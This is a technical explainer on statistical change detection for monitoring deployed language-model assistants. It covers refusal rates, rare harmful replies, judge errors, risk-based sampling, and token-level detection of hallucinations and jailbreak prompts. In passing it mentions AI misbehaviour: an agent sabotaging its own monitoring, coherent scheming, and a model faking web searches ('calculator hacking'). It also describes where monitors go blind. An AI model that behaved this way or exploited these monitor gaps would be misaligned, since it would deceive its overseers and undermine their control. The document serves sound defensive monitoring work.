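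In simulations with 100 streams, this procedure reported more of the true changes and reported them sooner than an earlier CUSUM-based method with a comparable guarantee. Other methods limit the false discovery rate without dividing by time. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), this requires the threshold to keep rising, so a late change can take a very long time to detect.

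Identifying which behaviours have changed is harder than detecting that something has changed, because each reported monitor needs enough evidence of its own, while a single overall alarm can combine weak evidence from many monitors. A team that would roll back the latest update after any alarm may need only the overall alarm.

#### When the judge can't check everything

Fifty checks per conversation may be too many to run. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) studies a monitor that can check only one of M streams at a time. The method usually checks the most suspicious stream and sometimes a random one. At a given threshold, its ARL is at least the ARL for one stream divided by M, so the threshold again needs to rise only logarithmically with M to keep the same ARL guarantee.

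The search itself takes many conversations, however. The probability that the method picks a stream at random is the number of streams, M, divided by the cube root of the time since the estimated change point, capped at 1. With 50 streams, every choice would be random for the first 125,000 conversations, which is four months in the running example. Near-optimal delay is guaranteed only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and 50 streams at this rate are far from that limit.

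### When the baseline is only an estimate

All these thresholds are based on a refusal rate of exactly 2% before the change. Suppose the team estimated this rate from 100 refusals in 5,000 conversations. The standard error is 0.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2.2%. At that rate, W still drifts downwards, but only about half as fast, and the ARL shrinks from 100 days to about 24. If the true rate is 1.8%, the ARL grows to about 600 days.

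The effect is so large because the error enters the exponent. Pollak and Tartakovsky show that the ARL grows in proportion to e^(ωh), where ω is the ω from the delay formula for an imperfect score. With the correct baseline, ω is 1. At a true rate of 2.2%, ω is only 0.55, so raising the threshold also adds much less protection against false alarms than the team expects.

More data help, but slowly. As with the calibration sets for e-detectors, even with 20,000 conversations, an estimate that is off by one standard error roughly halves the average run length (ARL).

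Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, propose accounting for this uncertainty when setting the threshold. They resample the baseline data to see how far off the estimate could be, then adjust the threshold so that the detector achieves the desired performance with a chosen probability. Their method also works for detectors based on regression models, so it suits a risk-adjusted CUSUM whose expected refusal rates come from past data.

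For a single rate, the team can roughly account for uncertainty in the baseline without resampling. With 5,000 baseline conversations, it can be about 90% confident that the true rate is below 2.25%. Keeping the ARL at 100 days even at 2.25% requires raising h from 5.3 to 8.6, which increases the delay from 1.9 to 3.4 days. With 20,000 baseline conversations, the delay would be 2.5 days. In this example, uncertainty about one baseline adds almost as much delay as running 50 monitors.

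#### Learning the baseline while monitoring

A monitor can also do without a separate baseline sample. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, split the data so far at every possible point and use Fisher's exact test to check whether the later part contains improbably many of the total refusals. The test treats that total as fixed, so it doesn't require knowing the true refusal rate. The largest value over all splits, after some smoothing, measures the evidence for a change.

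The researchers set the threshold by simulating a million streams of 2,000 observations. They chose a separate threshold for each observation so that the chance of a false alarm, given no earlier one, stayed constant. This avoids too many early alarms. They simulated events occurring at a rate of 50%, where false alarms are most frequent, so the method is cautious for rarer events. With a target ARL of 500, the actual ARL was 500 at 50%, about 630 at 5% and about 1,000 at 1%. A refusal monitor would therefore detect changes more slowly than necessary, though a team could rerun the simulation at a rate closer to its own.

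As with the detector that bets against every possible baseline, a change can come too early to be found. Saha and Ramdas put a number on this for detectors that don't know the baseline and limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. If the change comes after T observations, the chance of ever detecting it is at most

(T × D₀ + ln 2) / ln(1/α).

With α = 5% and a rise from 2% to 3% after 500 judged conversations, that is about 56%, however long the monitor runs afterwards. If an update goes wrong on the afternoon of launch day, the changed behaviour could therefore become the monitor's baseline. This is a good reason to collect baseline data before launch or to compare the first days with a pinned reference.

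## How fast rare harmful behaviour can be detected

Unjustified refusals are common enough to monitor with a small daily sample. Replies that could endanger someone are hundreds or thousands of times rarer. CUSUM can detect a change in their rate too, but only after enough of them have occurred, and the judge's false flags can easily outnumber the real cases.

### Published rates

Companies that run large assistants have begun to publish how often harmful behaviour occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the last reply in each of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health emergency. *Who’s in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues,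 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic, which runs Claude.ai, the most common severe form was a distorted view of reality, in about one in 1,300 conversations. IT Brief Australia reports on a monitor for the coding agents that OpenAI's employees use.

| What was counted | Product | Rate per 100,000 | Counted per |
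|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | ChatGPT | 3.7 | Reply |
| Support for extremism | ChatGPT | 4.6 | Reply |
| Disallowed sexual content | ChatGPT | 110 | Reply |
| Claims that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | ChatGPT | 322 | Reply |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | ChatGPT | 10 | Message |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | ChatGPT | 70 | Weekly user |
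| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Claude.ai | 77 | Conversation |
| Alerts of moderate severity | OpenAI's internal coding agents | Under 10 | Session |

These rates are hard to compare because each source counts something different. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message, and they describe the users' condition, not mistakes by the model. The coding figure comes from about 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions, and many of them came from employees deliberately testing the system. The grading is also uncertain, because clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

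Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content through three model upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In six of the 27 comparisons, the rate at least doubled. It rose more than tenfold only once, when support for extremism went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. A useful monitor therefore has to detect doublings as well as larger jumps. This is difficult because the rates also vary between upgrades. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

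### Counting in harmful conversations

Suppose the assistant behaves harmfully in one of every 100,000 conversations, which is once a day. A judge checks every conversation, and we assume for now that it makes no mistakes. The team accepts one false alarm a year.

The refusal monitor was a Bernoulli CUSUM, which is a CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes. The increments are simpler when the events are rare. To detect a rise from a tiny rate p₀ to r times that rate, the team adds ln r for each harmful conversation and subtracts about (r − 1)p₀ for any other.

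When the test is set to detect a tenfold rise, each harmful conversation adds 2.3 to the sum and each harmless one subtracts 0.00009. The subtractions total 9 a day, so about six hours without a harmful conversation cancel the 2.3 added by the last one. The approximation used for refusals gives a threshold of 7.8 for one false alarm a year. Starting from zero, the sum reaches that threshold if four harmful conversations occur within about four hours, or five within about ten hours.

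The sum falls at a steady rate between harmful conversations, so the team only has to update it when one occurs. Ross and colleagues mention an older method that monitors the gaps between events directly.

A detector built for other kinds of data can fail badly on scores for rare harm. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) examined a Bitcoin trading platform where 56% of users' ratings of each other had the same value. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed ratings did worse than a simple moving average against several kinds of fraud. Reducing each rating to "positive" or "not positive" discarded about 14% of the information about one type of fraud, but let a Bernoulli CUSUM use the rest. Scores for rare harm are even more lopsided than these ratings, because almost all are zero.

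The average delay in conversations is again

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / D₁,

where D₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence after the change. For rare events, D₁ is about p₀(r ln r − r + 1). Multiplying the delay by the new rate, rp₀, gives the number of harmful conversations before the alarm:

(h − 1 + e^−h) / (ln r − 1 + 1/r).

The baseline rate affects the number of harmful conversations needed for detection only through the threshold h. The team needs about five to detect a tenfold rise and about 20 to detect a doubling. If the baseline is one harmful conversation a day, detection takes about half a day after a tenfold rise and about ten days after a doubling.

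If the behaviour were ten times rarer, a tenfold rise could be detected after only about three harmful conversations, because chance clusters would be rarer and the threshold could be lower. But those three conversations would take three days to occur. A lower baseline rate changes the number of harmful conversations needed only a little, but can make the wait for them very long.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the delay

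Now suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The second judge in the table below has a further check on its flags, which reduces the false positives to one in a million conversations and the sensitivity to 80%. The numbers in brackets are counts of harmful conversations before the alarm.

| Labels | Tenfold rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.5 days (5) | 10 days (20) |
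| 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 12 days (120) | 150 days (300) |
| 80% sensitivity, one false positive in a million | 0.6 days (6) | 12 days (25) |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 100 false flags a day, compared with 0.9 correct ones. If the harmful behaviour becomes ten times as common, the expected daily total rises from 101 to 109 flags, but chance alone typically moves the total up or down by ten. If the behaviour becomes twice as common, the expected total rises by less than one flag.

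A delay of 150 days is nearly useless when the team accepts one false alarm a year. A detector that ignored the conversations and raised an alarm each day with a probability of 1 in 365 would also average one false alarm a year, and its average delay after any change would be a year. The real monitor takes 150 days, so alarms come only about two and a half times as often after the doubling as before it. An alarm is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. If the team reduced false alarms to one in ten years, an alarm would be stronger evidence, but the delay would grow to about 16 months.

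When false positives outnumber true cases, the divergence is roughly s²Δ²/(2f), where s and f are again the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and Δ is the rise in the true rate. This gives

delay ≈ 2f(h − 1 + e^−h) / (s²Δ²).

At a given threshold, the delay is proportional to the false-positive rate and inversely proportional to the square of the rise in harmful conversations. A tenfold rise adds nine times as many harmful conversations as a doubling, so at the same threshold the doubling would take 81 times as long to detect. In the table, it takes only about 12 times as long because the team has to lower the threshold from 4.8 to 1.3 to get one false alarm a year. At a threshold of 4.8, detecting the doubling would take more than two and a half years.

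The false-positive rate matters so much because almost every conversation is harmless, and the judge could wrongly flag any of those. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the site's rules. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives, as long as the model still finds enough of the violations.

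The delays in the table are only order-of-magnitude estimates. For the tenfold rise with perfect labels, one harmful conversation moves the sum almost a third of the way to the threshold. With steps this large, the actual wait for a false alarm is about two years instead of one. A function in the R package by Gomon and colleagues uses simulation to find a more accurate threshold for a chosen false-alarm probability, such as 5% in a year at a hospital with one operation a day.

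The table also assumes a known baseline, which is hard to obtain for rare behaviour. The team would need 100 days of full traffic to collect 100 harmful conversations, and its estimate would still typically be off by 10%. A smaller sample can be very misleading. OpenAI graded new replies to about 100,000 public conversations and could measure rates as low as 0.001%, or one case. A single case is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

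CUSUM is already close to optimal, so a better detector wouldn't help much. To detect changes sooner, the team needs more accurate labels or conversations that contain more of the behaviour.

### Checking the flags a second time

The judge flags about 101 conversations a day. A person could read them all in three to four hours, at two minutes each. A stronger, more expensive judge could also check them, since it would have to read only one conversation in a thousand.

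To achieve the result in the last row of the table, the second check must confirm no more than one in 1,000 false flags and keep eight of every nine correct ones. This is hard because the first judge has already removed the easy cases. Dobi and colleagues report that the posts their model wrongly flagged were rarely harmless and usually borderline. A stronger judge may also misread the same conversations as the first, especially if the two models are related.

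The second check doesn't have to be that good. If it wrongly confirms one false flag in 100, one false flag a day remains, about as many as there are true cases. The delays are then 0.9 days for a tenfold rise and 19 days for a doubling. Reducing false flags further helps less, because the remaining delay comes mainly from waiting for harmful conversations to occur. If people check the flags only once a day, waiting for that check can add more to the 0.9-day delay than the remaining false flags do.

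The second check can't recover harmful conversations that the first judge misses, so the first judge should flag generously. This is practical because computation is inexpensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations Google's Gemini model already computes while processing a prompt. The system accepts the probe's verdict if its score is very low or very high. Otherwise, a language model decides.

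When the system sent 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the statistical uncertainty was large. One version had a lower error measure than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probes still had difficulty with deliberate evasion. A team that monitors rare harm should also send cases with very high probe scores to the language model, since even a few high-scoring false alarms a day would outnumber the real cases.

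### Judging only part of the traffic

Before a change, the team sees one harmful conversation every 100 days if it judges a random 1% of conversations, as it does for refusals. The next table uses the same judges and false alarm rate as before, one false alarm a year.

| Labels on a random 1% of traffic | Tenfold rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 17 days | 130 days |
| 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 160 days | 330 days |
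| 80% sensitivity, one false positive in a million | 21 days | 145 days |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of harmful behaviour with the ordinary judge takes almost as long as with a detector that raises alarms at random. Even perfect labels on 1% of the traffic are no better overall than the ordinary judge on all of it. A team that can't afford to run a good judge on all its traffic would do better to run a cheaper one on everything and check its flags than to run the good one on a small random sample.

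Random sampling works well for common faults. *Wink* (2026) describes classifiers that look for misbehaviour in coding agents, such as ignored instructions and failed tool calls. The researchers ran them on 10% of a day's traffic, about 8,000 sessions. In a separate collection of 42,920 sessions, about 29% contained misbehaviour. At that rate, more than 2,000 of the 8,000 sessions would contain it.

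#### Sampling risky conversations more often

When harm is rare, the team can direct the judge to the conversations where harm is most likely. Suppose a lightweight classifier marks 1% of the traffic as risky, and this 1% contains 80% of the harmful conversations. The ordinary judge checks all 1,000 risky conversations each day, and the team runs a separate CUSUM on them. The judge now produces one false flag a day instead of 100. The detection delay falls from 12 days to one for a tenfold rise in harm, and from 150 days to about 22 for a doubling.

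The judge will probably make more mistakes on risky conversations, because many of them are borderline. If it wrongly flags 1% of them instead of 0.1%, the two delays are about three days and about nine and a half weeks. Both are still much shorter than the delays from judging everything with the same judge and no second check.

This CUSUM can't detect harm in conversations that the classifier scores as safe, so the team should also judge a random sample of the remaining 99%. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to weight each judged conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the judge checks one in 100 of the remaining conversations, each harmful one it finds counts as 100. Without the weights, the team would greatly overestimate the rate.

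Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version of this idea. A post is more likely to be selected the more views it has and the higher its risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant ensures that even posts with a risk score of zero can be selected. In production, for the same number of labelled posts, this method yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Sampling too heavily from high scores makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers before using it to sample. Compared with ignoring the score, a power of 1 narrowed the confidence interval for the overall rate by 46%. A power of 2 narrowed it a little further, but a power of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1. At a power of 4, an occasional violation with a low score receives a very large weight and dominates the estimate.

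The weights also protect the estimate when the risk model gets worse. In the simulation, even a severe decline left the estimated rate noisier but almost unbiased. The separate CUSUM lacks this protection. If a new classifier puts different conversations into the risky group, the group's baseline changes and the team has to measure it again.

Another way to choose conversations is to look for signs from users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This speeds up detection much less than Pinterest's factor of 6 to 11, but nobody has to know in advance what kind of fault to look for. OpenAI has also developed a sampling method, LASER, which it says combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find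 the conversations most worth evaluating.

### Separating the severe cases

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a mildly harmful reply from a dangerous one. Suppose the assistant averages one harmful conversation a day, one in ten of them severe, and an update adds one severe conversation a day. The total doubles, and a monitor that counts all harmful conversations takes ten days to detect the change even with perfect labels. But severe conversations become 11 times as common, so a CUSUM that counts only those detects the change in about three days, even if the team runs both monitors and divides the allowance of one false alarm a year between them.

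This works only if the judge grades severity well. Sheahan had language models rate the severity of faults from 0 to 7 and compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 matched the experts better than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models. The grades also have to be much less noisy than the verdicts they replace, because wrongly grading one mild case as severe every few days would remove most of the advantage.

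### Prompts that provoke the behaviour

The team can also try to provoke harmful conversations instead of waiting for them. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. An update to GPT-5 in 2025 reduced the share of undesired replies from 23% to 9%. With 1,000 prompts, that is a fall from 230 bad replies to 90. A team could detect a change of that size, in either direction, in one evening.

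Results on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to real use. Williams and colleagues compared them with live traffic in 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The results correctly predicted the direction of the change in only seven cases. No model gave a bad reply to the extremism prompts, although the rate in live traffic rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 with one upgrade and from 0.8 to 4.6 with another.

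Replaying real conversations worked better. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it. They compared the new model's simulated rate with the old one's, which correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases. In the running example, a team with enough computing power could replay ten days of traffic overnight and collect about 20 harmful replies from a model whose rate had doubled, before any user had access to that model.

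Replays are less reliable for estimating the rate itself. Most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the true value, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Like a fixed list of prompts, replays miss new kinds of request.

Some behaviours are too rare to detect even with replays. *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025) notes that a prompt that seems harmless after a few tries may produce a harmful reply after many, and that a few prompts often account for most of the risk. It finds that the highest probabilities of a harmful reply grow predictably with the number of prompts, so researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment.

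Another approach is importance sampling. Researchers sample from an altered process that produces the rare output more often, then weight each result to undo the alteration. If an output has a probability of one in a million in the real model and one in 1,000 in the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.001. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests this method in a simple setting, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it to harmful replies. The method can show whether an update has made a harmful reply to a particular prompt more likely, but not how often users send that prompt.

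### When one case is enough

If a harmful behaviour normally occurs less than once in 36.5 million conversations, the team should act on every confirmed case instead of waiting for a statistical alarm. The team would normally act less than once a year, which is no more often than the CUSUM raises false alarms, and each time it would be responding to something harmful that really happened.

This group is for behaviours that could do severe or irreversible harm and should practically never occur, such as an agent sabotaging its own monitoring. The team should decide in advance which behaviours belong in it. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI reserves the highest severity level of its coding-agent monitor for cases such as coherent scheming, and no real session reached that level in five months. If the monitor would have caught every such case, even 20 million sessions without one would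 imply a rate below about one in seven million. At a rate that low, a single confirmed case would deserve an immediate response.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes how OpenAI took an internal model offline after severe problems and worked on new safeguards, without waiting to find out whether their rate had risen.

A person has to confirm a flagged case before the team acts on it, because even a judge with one false positive in a million conversations would produce a false case every ten days at 100,000 conversations a day. The team can also send the prompt from that case to the assistant 100 times. If 50 of the replies are harmful, the fault is systematic, and the team can start fixing it without knowing how many users have encountered it.

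### Behaviour the judge does not recognise

These delays apply only if the judge recognises the behaviour. If it doesn't, its sensitivity is zero, and the number of flags stays the same however common the behaviour becomes. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues now track this as "calculator hacking", which occurred in 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A judge with a fixed list of older faults would not have counted any of these cases.

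To find such faults, Williams and colleagues run a separate automated audit that looks for misbehaviour outside the list. They calculated that a new fault would almost certainly appear at least ten times in 700,000 replies if it occurred in about one in 35,000. This assumes that there are at most ten new kinds of fault, and that the audit finds anything that appears ten times. The team in the running example has 700,000 conversations a week, so a new fault that occurs once a day could easily escape the audit. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is also thin. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before release, but that was one fairly common fault.

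Measuring what a judge misses is hard even for known behaviour. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge overlooks one harmful conversation every ten days, and people would have to read about a million unflagged conversations to find it. Teams therefore usually estimate sensitivity from cases they have written or already found, which are likely to be easier to recognise than the ones they missed. OpenAI's coding monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, but this comparison can't reveal faults that both missed.

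## Detecting a change within one response or conversation

The monitors described so far follow one long stream made from many conversations. A team may also want to detect that a reply has started to go wrong while the assistant is still writing it, for example because the assistant has begun inventing facts. The stream is then a single reply or conversation, and the observations are its tokens, reasoning steps or turns.

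Each conversation starts a new, short stream, and a change may come only a few tokens before the end. A false alarm also does a different kind of harm, because it interrupts a user who asked a reasonable question. The average run length (ARL) is a poor guide, since most streams end long before a detector with a useful ARL raises a false alarm. It makes more sense to limit the chance of a false alarm before the stream ends. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists this among three common criteria.

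That chance has to be very small, because a detector that wrongly stops 1% of good conversations in the running example would interrupt about 1,000 users a day. *Exstill* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's safety classifiers, one of which scores each reply token by token and halts it when the score crosses a threshold. In Anthropic's evaluation, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 380 extra refusals a day in the running example.

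It is also hard to say exactly when a reply goes wrong. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, simulated customer-service dialogues and made the agent depart from its procedure at a chosen turn. Human annotators placed the start of the fault at that turn in 67% of cases, and within one turn of it in 77%. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that labels for single tokens are unreliable, because whether a word is harmful often depends on its context. A measured delay of a few tokens is no more precise than the labels used to measure it. Detectors can also stop a reply too soon. *NExT-Guard* (2026) found that, on 300 unsafe responses, two existing safeguards often intervened before the first token annotators had marked unsafe.

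### How fast a detector can notice a hallucination

Itkin treats the start of a hallucination as a change point. The experiments used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers with hallucinated passages marked by people. The test set contains 2,700 answers of about 126 tokens each, and 943 of the answers include a hallucination. The detectors received 33 features for each token, including text statistics, log-probabilities from the model that wrote the answer, and signals from a model that checks whether one statement supports or contradicts another.

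The features have an estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.5 per token. With an ARL of 100 tokens, the first-order delay is therefore ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Average delay in tokens |
|---|---|
| CUSUM that assumes normally distributed features | 41 |
| Linear score, each token on its own | 31 |
| Nonlinear score, each token on its own | 18 |
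| Nonlinear score with CUSUM | 13 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 |

The CUSUM in the first row is the textbook version, but the normal distribution fits these features poorly, so the detector sums the wrong log-likelihood ratios. The nonlinear score comes from a classifier that ignores earlier tokens, and it detects the change more than twice as fast. A recurrent network, which also uses earlier tokens, is faster still.

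Most of the improvement comes from a better score for single tokens. The delay falls by about 19 tokens between the linear score and the recurrent network with CUSUM. The better score accounts for 12.9 of these, and accumulating evidence over time accounts for 4.5. The network's memory contributes the other 1.9, which is within the statistical noise. This fits the delay formula for an imperfect score, since CUSUM can only add up the information in the score.

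Itkin tried to get more information into the score by having the model write five alternative answers and checking whether the sentence containing each token contradicted them. This gave the features new information about hallucinations, but a network trained on them didn't detect hallucinations any faster. Changing the training objective didn't help either.

#### What an ARL of 100 tokens means

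An ARL of 100 tokens is shorter than the average answer. If false alarms came at random, about 70% of faultless 120-token answers would trigger at least one. To limit false alarms to 1% of such answers, a team would need an ARL of about 12,000 tokens.

Even with this generous allowance for false alarms, the per-token scores and the recurrent network caught only 24% to 40% of the hallucinations. The delays in the table are averages over only the hallucinations each detector caught. If the delay for a missed hallucination is counted as running to the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

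For comparison, a detector that ignored the text and raised an alarm at each token with a probability of 1 in 100 would give its first alarm after the change in about 25% of 120-token answers that go wrong halfway, with an average delay of 27 tokens. The linear score is hardly better. The recurrent network also catches no more hallucinations, but its delay of 11.5 tokens suggests that it does respond to them. A hallucinated passage lasts 11 tokens on average, so the user has often received all of it by the time of the alarm.

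The theoretical delay of 1.3 tokens is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent tokens and rare false alarms, and neither assumption holds here. Itkin also used only one collection of answers, so the exact delays may differ for other collections.

### Accumulating weak evidence within a prompt

Accumulating evidence matters more when the evidence in each token is weak but continues over many tokens. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) looked for jailbreaks in which an attacker appends machine-generated text to a harmful request. Filters can catch clumsy versions because the model assigns the text a low probability, but newer versions read fluently.

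Their detector uses the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The baseline is the median entropy over the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. The detector subtracts this baseline from the entropy at each token of the user's message, divides by the typical variation and feeds the result into a CUSUM. When the CUSUM raises an alarm, its most recent reset marks the estimated start of the added text.

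The researchers tested it on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts that were about equally improbable to the model. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model, the detector's F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best method that averages improbability over a fixed window. CUSUM's F1 was higher than that of a limit applied to each token separately, by 0.12 with entropy and 0.14 with improbability. Switching between the two signals changed F1 by at most 0.06. The choice of detector therefore mattered more than the choice of signal, unlike in the hallucination experiments. This is probably because the added text continues to the end of the message, so a small shift has time to build up, whereas most hallucinated passages are short.

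Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 rather than one that guarantees an ARL, and they don't claim that the detector is optimal. They also set the allowance K to zero. On harmless text, the sum then has no tendency to fall, so it can reach the threshold by chance if the prompt is long enough. The ARL grows only with the square of the threshold, whereas with a suitable allowance it grows exponentially.

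The best threshold for F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and here they made up half the prompts. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise around 20,000 false alarms a day in the running example, although ordinary prompts may be easier to classify than these. When the researchers tuned the threshold without one type of attack and then tested on that type, the average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the window method. Much of this drop probably occurred because each test contained fewer attacks, which lowers F1 even if the detector works equally well.

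The detector is more useful for deciding which prompts need a second check. In a stream where 4% of prompts were attacks, it reduced the number of prompts sent to a separate safety classifier, LLaMA Guard, by 42% without lowering F1.

Evidence can also build up over several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe although no single turn crosses the limit. To detect such cases, *SafeDream* (2026) runs a CUSUM on per-turn risk scores. It subtracts the average score of harmless conversations, so it also has no downward drift. Accumulating evidence can reduce false alarms too. A probe that raises an alarm based on its highest token score may react to one suspicious word in a harmless reply. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) required several parts of the text to support the alarm, which improved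 the detection rate by about 36% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used CUSUM to detect a welcome change, the point where a model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning. After each step, they asked for a provisional answer and measured its entropy, which drops sharply when the model settles. Stopping at the alarm saved 11.1% of the tokens, with an average accuracy of 63%, about three points higher than the best competing method. False alarms are harmful here too, because fewer than 20% of the provisional answers were correct before the drop.

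### Testing whether an agent will fail

An agent that works through a task in steps often has a verifier, a model that scores each step. Stopping the agent when the score falls below, say, 0.1 doesn't limit false alarms to 10%, even if the scores are accurate probabilities of success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns the scores into a test that does limit false alarms.

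The test asks whether the scores so far look more like those of a failed run or a successful one. After step t, it computes the density ratio

Mₜ = p(scores so far, if the run fails) / p(scores so far, if it succeeds).

The ratio uses the whole sequence of scores, so the scores may depend on one another and may change as the task proceeds. The team doesn't know the two probabilities, but it can train a classifier on past runs to estimate the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If a share π of past runs succeeded, the ratio is

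Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and after three steps the classifier gives this run a 20% chance of success. Then M is 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

If the ratio were exact, M would be an e-process, and stopping runs when M reached 1/α would stop at most a fraction α of the successful ones. An estimated ratio doesn't guarantee this, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of successful runs. They record the highest value of M in each run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin to allow for the limited number of runs.

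The method needs more data as the false-alarm limit gets stricter. With the settings in the paper, a limit of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs, and a limit of 0.1% requires more than 10,000. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the researchers allowed the test to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them and caught 78% of the failures. The raw verifier score caught 84% of the failures but stopped 60% of the successful runs. On mathematics problems, where the limit was 30%, the test took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

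Limits this high may be acceptable for saving computation, but not for interrupting users. The savings are also modest, since in one comparison on the mathematics problems the agent still used 84% of the tokens, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

#### A single threshold can be enough

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this test with a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold chosen from labelled examples. With 199 safe conversations and a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, one version takes the highest threshold that flags at most nine of them, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. This keeps the rate at or below 5% on average over possible sets of examples.

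The researchers tested the monitors on mathematics solutions and harmful conversations. The simple monitor caught about as many failures as the density-ratio test, and caught them earlier. On mathematics, it typically raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. The speed comparison is slightly biased towards the simple monitor, because each method's delay is measured only on the failures it caught, and the density-ratio test caught more on mathematics. With a threshold of 1/α, the density-ratio test exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by the small model Mistral-7B, which can happen when the ratio is estimated.

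Sadhuka and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for the density ratio. On HotpotQA, a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught only 36% of the failures. The quality of the verifiers may explain the difference. A good verifier bases each score on everything written so far, so accumulating evidence across scores adds little.

Changing the score made a much larger difference in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, the monitors detected more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when the score came from a specialised verifier, and about half when it came from Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain.

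Both methods assume that new conversations resemble the labelled ones. If the verifier tends to give medical replies lower scores, the false-alarm rate will rise when the share of medical conversations doubles, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Conversations that decline from the first turn

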